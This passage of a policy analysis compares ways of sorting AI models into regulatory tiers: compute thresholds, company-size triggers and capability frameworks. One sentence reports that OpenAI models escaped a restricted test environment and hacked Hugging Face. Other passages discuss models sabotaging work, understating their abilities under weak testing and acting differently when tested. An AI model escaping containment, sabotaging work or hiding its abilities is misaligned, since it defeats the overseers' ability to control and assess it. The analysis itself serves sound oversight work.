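The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the full Parliament would vote in December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* reports that the member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members include notified bodies, warned that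 fewer independent assessments would leave gaps in safety, though it has an interest in saying so because its members would lose business. It suggested giving less scrutiny to manufacturers with a proven record of quality, which would base the level of scrutiny on past results instead of a prediction.

### Applying the two designs to AI

A list of types would remove much of the discretion that AI developers have under self-classification. If a regulator had classified "software that ranks job applicants", the company with the ranking tool could not give itself a score of 55. It could only argue that its product did not belong to that type. A list works best for software with one recognisable job. An AI agent might both rank applicants and pay invoices, so it would fit several types or none.

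The FDA's rule that new types start in the highest class would protect the public from unfamiliar AI systems, but it could require too much review in a field where so much is new. Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems launched in a year match no listed type, and each heavy review takes 100 hours. Those reviews would take 30,000 hours, and a regulator without the staff would have to postpone them or let the systems through without full review, as happened with class III devices after 1976. The regulator would therefore need a quick way to move harmless systems to a lower class, like De Novo but shorter. It would also have to keep updating the list, since a type that was safe when its software only displayed information may become dangerous once the software acts on that information.

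AI developers release new versions often, and they could avoid a full assessment every few months by showing that each model is about as safe as the last one. Small increases in risk can add up, however. In the hypothetical symptom app, ten such comparisons, each with a one-point margin, allowed the share of missed heart attacks to rise from 5% to 15%. If the regulator had compared every version with the original app, the same margin would have kept the share at 6% or below.

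A fixed reference helps only if someone has tested it thoroughly and it still does the same job as the new product. The regulator could refuse comparisons with any model its maker has withdrawn for safety reasons, and require a new full assessment of any model that can do things the reference could not. A developer might deny that its model can do anything new, so the regulator would need its own way to check.

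## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold moves a model into a heavier review tier once its training exceeds a set number of operations, so nobody has to predict how much harm the model will do. For the ranking tool, the threshold applies to the larger firm that trained the language model and rarely to the company that sells the tool.

### Counting the operations

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token in the training data, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help predict the next token. The other four help work out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. Training compute is therefore about

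C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The leading American labs do not publish these figures for their strongest models, so outsiders can only estimate how much compute was used to train them.

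P should count only the parameters that each token passes through, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 37 billion out of 671 billion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time, and define P as the total. Applying that definition to DeepSeek-V3 gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the threshold. The Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, avoids this mistake.

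A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time would require each chip to average about 340 trillion a second, which is believable for that type of chip. If the two methods disagreed by a factor of ten, a regulator would know that one of the developer's figures was wrong.

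The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported compute. A developer could therefore honestly report 7.8 × 10^24 when the true figure was just over 10^25. This error is small compared with that of an honest forecast of harm, which could typically be off by a factor of eleven.

However, compute is only an indirect sign of harm. If its correlation with true harm is ρ (with both on a log scale), it is as informative as an impact estimate with a reliability of ρ². A correlation of 0.7 would give a reliability of about 0.5, no better than the noisy estimates in the earlier example. The actual correlation is hard to measure as long as large-scale harms from AI models are rare.

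### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute to trigger review. It relies on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and how well it predicts unseen data. Models that predict better tend to have broader abilities. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people are likely to depend on it.

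Developers also know the figure early, because they have to reserve chips before a large training run. The cost of those chips keeps most small developers out of the heavy tier. Suppose a company rents chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, uses half that speed and pays $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours and cost about $11 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $112 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours 10^26 partly because only a few companies can afford such runs, and only once or twice a year.

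The size of the regulator also limits how low a compute threshold can be. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If four people needed a month to check a developer's safety evaluations for one model, the whole unit could check 120 models a year and do nothing else. That would be enough to cover the models above 10^25 operations, of which the research group Epoch AI counted just over 30 in June 2025. It would not be enough for a threshold of 10^23 operations. Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that level by July 2025, and another 126 possibly above it, as The Stack reported.

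Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that critics of thresholds would hurt start-ups. If regulators dropped thresholds and measured danger directly, every new model would need expensive tests that only the largest companies could easily pay for. The article proposes using compute to decide which models to test, and restricting models based only on the results. Heim and Koessler take a similar view, though they would allow some precautions based on compute alone if regulators could remove them later.

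### How the EU threshold works

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The first is 10^23 operations. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more compute than this and can produce language, images or video. Its developer must then provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations.

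The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so notification can come months before release. A developer that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can still put the model in the tier.

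A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this tier. It must show that the model does not match the most advanced models, for instance with test results or forecasts of them. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to leave the tier, since a model with safeguards still has dangerous abilities. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

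When the maker of a hiring tool claims an exemption, the claim stands unless an authority challenges it. The compute threshold reverses this default, so a developer above the 10^25 threshold stays in the heavy tier unless the Commission agrees to let it out. If the Commission has too few staff to look at a case, the result is a needless review rather than a missed one.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The power to designate models could correct missed cases, but it depends on someone outside the company noticing them, since a developer with a dangerous model below the threshold has a motive to keep quiet. By contrast, a developer with a harmless model above the threshold has both the information and the motive to contest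 its tier.

### When someone else modifies the model

If another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cut-off for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies a model trained with more than 10^25 operations therefore faces a lower cut-off if it doesn't know the original figure.

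The rule exempts nearly all small businesses. For example, if the ranking company fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens of job applications, it would use about 2.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/50,000 of the cut-off.

Small modifications can add up, much as small differences did between medical devices and their predicates. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the total would nearly double without any of them becoming the provider. Some modifications also use very little compute but change a model's behaviour, for example by removing its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The Commission says its criterion is only indicative and it may change its approach.

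### Who is in the tier

The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Commission did not release the full list.

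The number of recipients doesn't show how many developers have notified the Commission. Some recipients may have only models between 10^23 and 10^25, and one developer can have several models above 10^25. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders could compare this list with their own compute estimates and ask why a model was missing.

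It is also unclear when the duties begin for models that a developer has not released, and a lower compute threshold would not resolve this. Training can trigger notification, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the New York Times report summarised by Uuk, this is a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

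### Thresholds in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US federal compute threshold by requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal those laws.

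California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26. Huxiu notes that later retraining counts towards the total. A developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

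New York's RAISE Act, as legislators originally passed it in June 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. At the prices in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, so the two thresholds were nearly equivalent. If chip prices had halved, a developer could have used nearly 1.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's, including a $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

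An Illinois law also names development as a trigger, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in the state laws begin when a developer deploys its model.

People who want to regulate AI by compute disagree widely about where to set the thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Their thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring for training range from 10^22 to 10^25 operations, and their thresholds for banning it range from 10^24 to 10^27. Some of this disagreement reflects different aims, since a treaty to halt AI progress needs a lower limit than a rule that requires large companies to file paperwork.

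### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about four each year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. Developers also find better methods, so the same ability takes less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. The table assumes that both trends continue and that the threshold started at the compute used by the largest run.

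| Years since the threshold was set | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold | Compute that matches the original threshold's performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% of the threshold |
| 1 | 4 | 35% |
| 2 | 16 | 13% |
| 3 | 64 | 4% |

The last column is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 5 to 14 months, so after three years the matching compute could be from 0.7% to 17% of the threshold. Their data also end before the recent growth of reasoning models.

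GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by a common estimate. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year from there, the largest run of early 2026 would use about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, or 130 times the EU threshold. By then the EU tier would include many models far behind the best ones. Over the same three years, the compute needed to match GPT-4's performance would have fallen to about 9 × 10^23 operations, well below the threshold.

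Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. If they want to catch new dangers when they first appear, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow. Transformer proposes raising it whenever tests on one generation of models find nothing dangerous. But if a frontier model turns out to help people make biological weapons, smaller developers will be able to build similar models with less compute each year. To keep covering such models, regulators would have to lower the threshold and supervise many more developers.

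Heim and Koessler accept both arguments. They add that society may learn to defend itself against an AI ability, which would be another reason to raise the threshold. The choice may ultimately depend on how many staff the regulator has, since a threshold that falls as efficiency improves could soon include hundreds of small companies.

The EU has partial remedies for both kinds of drift. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a developer slightly above 10^25 has a better argument for leaving the tier as others move ahead. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not have to go through the full legislative process, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, citing Pistillo and colleagues. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)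 reports that an internal note prioritized a review of the compute threshold for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission uses those criteria to designate models below the threshold, so it may update the threshold sooner than the safeguard for models the threshold misses.

### Compute that the rules do not count

A harder problem is that developers increasingly improve models' abilities in ways that total training compute barely reflects. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the main training run) made up 90% to 99% of that compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has an interest in how these rules turn out, but others can check the article's figures.

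Reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step, can make a model much more capable with little extra training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though o1 also spends more compute on each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on a hard mathematics test. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. If a model's pre-training used 9 × 10^24 operations, adding 10% for reasoning training would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24. The model would be much more capable but still below the EU threshold of 10^25.

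Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added about 1% more, and at most about 14%. This was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so now. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, and during that training the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The EU does count later training, so its total will reflect the growing use of compute at that stage. But it gives an operation of reasoning training the same weight as an operation of pre-training, although reasoning training may currently add much more ability per operation.

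Compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, the student kept 97% of the teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The European Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total, but it does count the compute used to generate private training data.

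Suppose a lab uses a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of training text for a student the size of DeepSeek-V3. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text requires 8.1 × 10^23 operations. With the student's own 3.3 × 10^24, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24, under half the EU threshold. Counting the teacher's training would raise it to 4.2 × 10^25. If the teacher wrote ten trillion tokens instead, the total would pass the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25, even under the current rule, which doesn't count the teacher's training. The lab could bring the total down to 3.3 × 10^24 by publishing the text, because the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

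Each exclusion has a sensible reason. A developer that finds text online may not know whether a model wrote it. If all of a teacher model's compute counted toward every student's total, even a tiny spelling-correction model could fall in the top tier. New York's original bill took a middle course, covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

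The EU also doesn't count the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Compute spent on use

A model can also become more capable after training if its user gives it tools or lets it work longer on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime it compares counts training compute, and that none attaches duties to the compute used to run the model. The compute counted toward a threshold is therefore the same whether the model answers in a second or searches for security holes for a week.

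Transformer suggests that regulators could count this compute too, but adding it to the total would not work well. If a model like DeepSeek-V3 makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses about 7.4 × 10^19 operations, which is negligible next to 10^25 even if one attempt finds the security hole. A popular chatbot built on the same model and writing a trillion tokens a day would use 10^25 operations in about four and a half months, mostly on harmless requests. The total would mainly measure popularity, which matters for some risks but which a regulator can measure more directly by counting users.

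*Beyond Training* concludes that training compute is still useful for a first screening of models but cannot govern what happens after training. Testing a model with its tools attached and plenty of time to think would address this limitation better than a new formula.

### Whether a first filter answers the critics

Hooker (2024) questions whether compute tracks risk at all and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. In their view, a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests can then show which are dangerous.

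This reply works well against the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because a second stage can release them after a few unnecessary evaluations, which the companies involved can afford. It works less well for missed cases, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. If reasoning training and distillation left a compute threshold catching only 40% of high-impact models, better tests at the second stage would not find the other 60%.

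Defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that the most advanced abilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and Epoch AI agrees that this will probably continue. Thresholds therefore work best as an early warning of new dangers, and become less useful once those abilities have spread to models trained with less compute.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A small model trained on genetic sequences with far fewer than 10^25 operations might help someone design a pathogen, and it may not count as general-purpose. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler expect other laws, such as rules for particular uses, to deal with some of the low-compute models that pose serious risks. Neither approach helps in fields that regulators have not yet considered.

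### Staying under the threshold

A developer can avoid the heavy tier by training slightly less, much as solar farm builders stopped at 49.9 megawatts. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because a model trained with less of it will generally be less capable, but this mainly discourages large cuts. When the largest runs grow fourfold each year, cutting compute to a tenth puts a developer about 20 months behind, while cutting it by 10% puts it less than a month behind. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations therefore has little reason not to stop at 9.9 × 10^24.

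If a developer cuts a model's training compute by 10% to stay under a threshold, the model is nearly as dangerous as before, but the regulator loses the notification and the evaluations. The loss to safety is small, since the model would have been near the threshold anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries, so any cut-off will separate some models that are almost the same. A regulator could ask for a short notification from 3 × 10^24 upwards and keep the heavy duties for models above 10^25. A developer would then have to give up much more compute to avoid notifying the regulator.

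Developers could also lie about how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares rely on self-reported compute and that none has an independent technical way to check it. A developer might leave out part of its training or spread it across several companies. Transformer doubts that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of getting caught.

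That chance depends on who else knows about the training run. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company records the chip-hours, much as Danish employers recorded wages. If a lab owns its data centres, there is no such outside record, although chip suppliers and electricity companies know roughly how large the data centres are. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler, which could help because many employees are likely to know about a large training run.

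Executive Order 14110 also required reports on large computing clusters, including those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Running at half its peak speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A regulator could use a list of clusters to identify companies that were able to cross the threshold and had not reported doing so, although the list would not show what any company had trained.

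### Thresholds for companies

The main alternative is to regulate developers according to their size or spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They suggest a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Epoch AI also mentions regulating organisations as a way to avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count.

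A company's total spending includes teacher models, reward models, failed experiments, models it uses only internally, and anything else it pays for. The table applies three triggers to five invented developers. The spending trigger is $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Developer | EU threshold (10^25) | California's upper tier (10^26 and $500 million revenue) | Spending trigger |
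|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab: 5 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion revenue, $8 billion spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New lab: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $2 billion spending | Yes | No, lighter duties only | Yes |
| Lab that sells a student (4 × 10^24) and keeps its teacher (3 × 10^26) in-house: $1 billion revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Not the student; the teacher is arguable | Yes | Yes |
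| Retailer that fine-tunes a small model: $50 billion revenue, $50 million spending | No | No | No |
| Small lab with an efficient method: 6 × 10^24 operations, $20 million revenue, $100 million spending | No | No | No |

A revenue test would miss the new lab, because investors can fund a very capable model years before it earns anything, and California uses the previous year's revenue. Requiring both compute and revenue spares poorly funded developers the paperwork, but it also exempts this well-funded lab. A revenue test alone would wrongly include the retailer.

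The lab that keeps its teacher in-house is harder to classify in the EU. The European Commission considers a model on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. The teacher may qualify, since the student would not exist without it, but the lab could argue that it used the teacher only for development. This question doesn't arise in California, where a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model, even if the model hasn't been released.

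Revenue is hard to understate because auditors and tax authorities already check it. Spending on AI research is easier to understate. A company could record some of it as ordinary software development or move it to a subsidiary, so the law would have to define which spending counts and combine the spending of affiliates, as California does for revenue. Companies could still cluster just below $1 billion, but a lab that reported its spending honestly would have to give up real research to stay there.

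A company trigger doesn't show which of a company's models needs the most attention. In the same month, a large lab might release a translation tool and an agent that can run a business, and both would come from a company in the top tier. The trigger works well for duties that apply to the whole organisation, such as security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The regulator would still need a way to choose which models to evaluate.

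None of the three triggers applies to the small lab with the efficient method, even if its model is as dangerous as the large lab's. The model could enter the heavy tier only if the Commission used its power to designate models below the threshold, and the Commission would first have to find out what the model can do.

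## Capability thresholds

The small lab with the efficient method could not avoid a capability threshold by using little compute, because the threshold would depend only on its model's abilities. But the developer is usually the one who assesses those abilities.

### What the frameworks promise

As Toh and Jain describe, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties stronger security and release controls to set levels of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must apply while OpenAI is developing it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets alert points below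 them, so that tests can give warning before a model reaches a threshold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Block dangerous requests, vet exempted users, pay people who find ways round the safeguards, guard against theft |
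| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few experts who could design them | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them |
| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers, or greatly speed up AI progress | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and the safeguards |

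A separate column lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Before version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, expects some readers to resent the move away from "hard commitments", but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

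Developers write their own frameworks, even where a law such as California's SB 53 binds them to those frameworks, so they can change both the thresholds and the tests. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists a revised threshold for new weapons among the changes in May. These revisions may well be improvements, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model stayed below a threshold or the threshold changed.

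### From definition to safeguards

The threshold for known weapons has the longest record. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps a science graduate build a biological weapon, so developers test related tasks. In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had the model scored 63%. The model clearly helped people write plans, but nobody knows how much a better plan raises the chance of a real weapon.

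Because tests might understate a model's abilities, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This margin meant that a model could fall short of a threshold and still need the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and extra security against theft of the model. Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve these safeguards.

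A model can be in the right tier and still lack some of the protection that tier requires. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a blog post about the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

### When nobody can rule it out

Under this rule, missing evidence is a reason for more protection. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite, because unknown answers get the lowest score.

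The rule follows because treating a dangerous model as safe does more harm than treating a safe model as dangerous. In the earlier two-tier example, full review was worthwhile above a 6% chance that a system was high-impact. "Ruling out" a capability means bringing its probability below such a cut-off. Suppose a developer's safeguards cost €20 million, mostly because they also block some legitimate biologists, and would avert €2 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. The cut-off is €20 million divided by €2 billion, or 1%, so a developer that is 97% sure its model is safe should still use the safeguards.

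None of the three frameworks sets a percentage like this. Without one, two people can agree about the evidence but disagree about whether it rules anything out. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment.

Critics of the rule can fairly object that nobody can rule out a capability completely. If the tests are poor enough, every new model goes into the heavy tier and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. That may be tolerable when the safeguard is a filter that most users never notice, but a year's delay would be much harder to defend.

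### A compute filter followed by tests

Suppose 10 of 1,000 models need full review. A compute filter keeps 50 models for testing, including 9 of the 10. Thorough tests catch 80% of those 9, or 7.2 on average. If developers test half-heartedly and catch only 50%, they find 4.5 on average.

The filter missed one dangerous model, and the half-hearted tests missed another 4.5. Testing the selected models thoroughly would find 2.7 more, while a perfect filter followed by the same half-hearted tests would find only 0.5 more. Testing all 1,000 models thoroughly would find 8, which is 0.8 more than thoroughly testing only those the filter selected, but it would take 20 times as many tests.

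Weak tests also make a clean result less reassuring. Before any testing, 18% of the 50 models need full review. The table assumes both kinds of test wrongly flag 10% of harmless models.

| Testing of the 50 models | Found | Missed, including one by the filter | Chance that a model with a clean result needs full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough (catches 80%) | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5% |
| Half-hearted (catches 50%) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 11% |

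With a 6% cut-off, a clean result exempts a model from full review only if the test was thorough. A regulator who knew that the tests were half-hearted would therefore send all 50 models to full review. This would find all nine dangerous models but require 41 unnecessary reviews instead of about four, and it would give developers a good reason to test properly next time.

If the regulator cannot tell good tests from poor ones, developers have an incentive to test poorly, because poor tests produce more results below the threshold and so lead to less review. This can happen even when every reported number is accurate. The regulator therefore needs to know how a developer tested as well as what the model scored. Otherwise developers can still in effect classify themselves, through the way they test instead of their answers to a questionnaire.

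### Half-hearted tests

Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation". It can mean giving the model better instructions, the right software tools, more time to think or more attempts. Suppose a model finds a serious security hole in one out of 20 attempts. A tester who lets it try once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed. A criminal can easily make 50 attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success to 92%.

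A test can understate a model's capabilities without the developer intending it. Thorough tests take skilled staff and computing time, which are both scarce just before a launch, and a low score gives nobody at the company a reason to delay the launch. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Outside testers don't necessarily have the means to do better. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR had ten working days of access and ran a small number of tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. If Anthropic had run some of those benchmarks half-heartedly, METR's assessment could have been wrong as a result.

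### Tests that every model passes

A test is saturated when every new model gets close to full marks, so it no longer separates strong models from one another. If a model at the threshold would score 95% and a much stronger one 98%, a score of 97% doesn't show whether a model is near the threshold or far above it. Developers can still use a saturated test to confirm that a model is weak, but the models they are unsure about are their newest ones, which all score near the top.

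Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to the blog post on its risk report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research abilities of models that are already public are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

Developers then fall back on evidence that depends more on judgement. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In an updated review, METR noted that the section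 relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring.

Between February and August, Anthropic updated the policy's threshold for automated research (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

### Wording that leaves room for judgement

Even a perfect test cannot settle whether a model would "significantly" help someone make a weapon. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated its cybersecurity capability as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model. Fortune reported that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

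OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Those tests were indirect. OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But the company wrote the rule, tested the model and then interpreted the rule, and at each step the less demanding reading saved it work. A regulator could leave less room for interpretation by asking a developer to state, before testing, which results would put a model over the threshold.

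### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross its automated research threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", for which the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

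Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both its compute and the efficiency of its methods. Together these have the same effect as multiplying compute by 9. At double the rate, the effect over one year would be the same as multiplying compute by 9 × 9 = 81.

The baseline is harder to determine. Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. The first is a hypothetical rate that Anthropic has to estimate, and the second depends on which generations it counts as free of AI help.

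In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR later read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed plausible the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

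METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July, the report's cut-off date, carried a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. But Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

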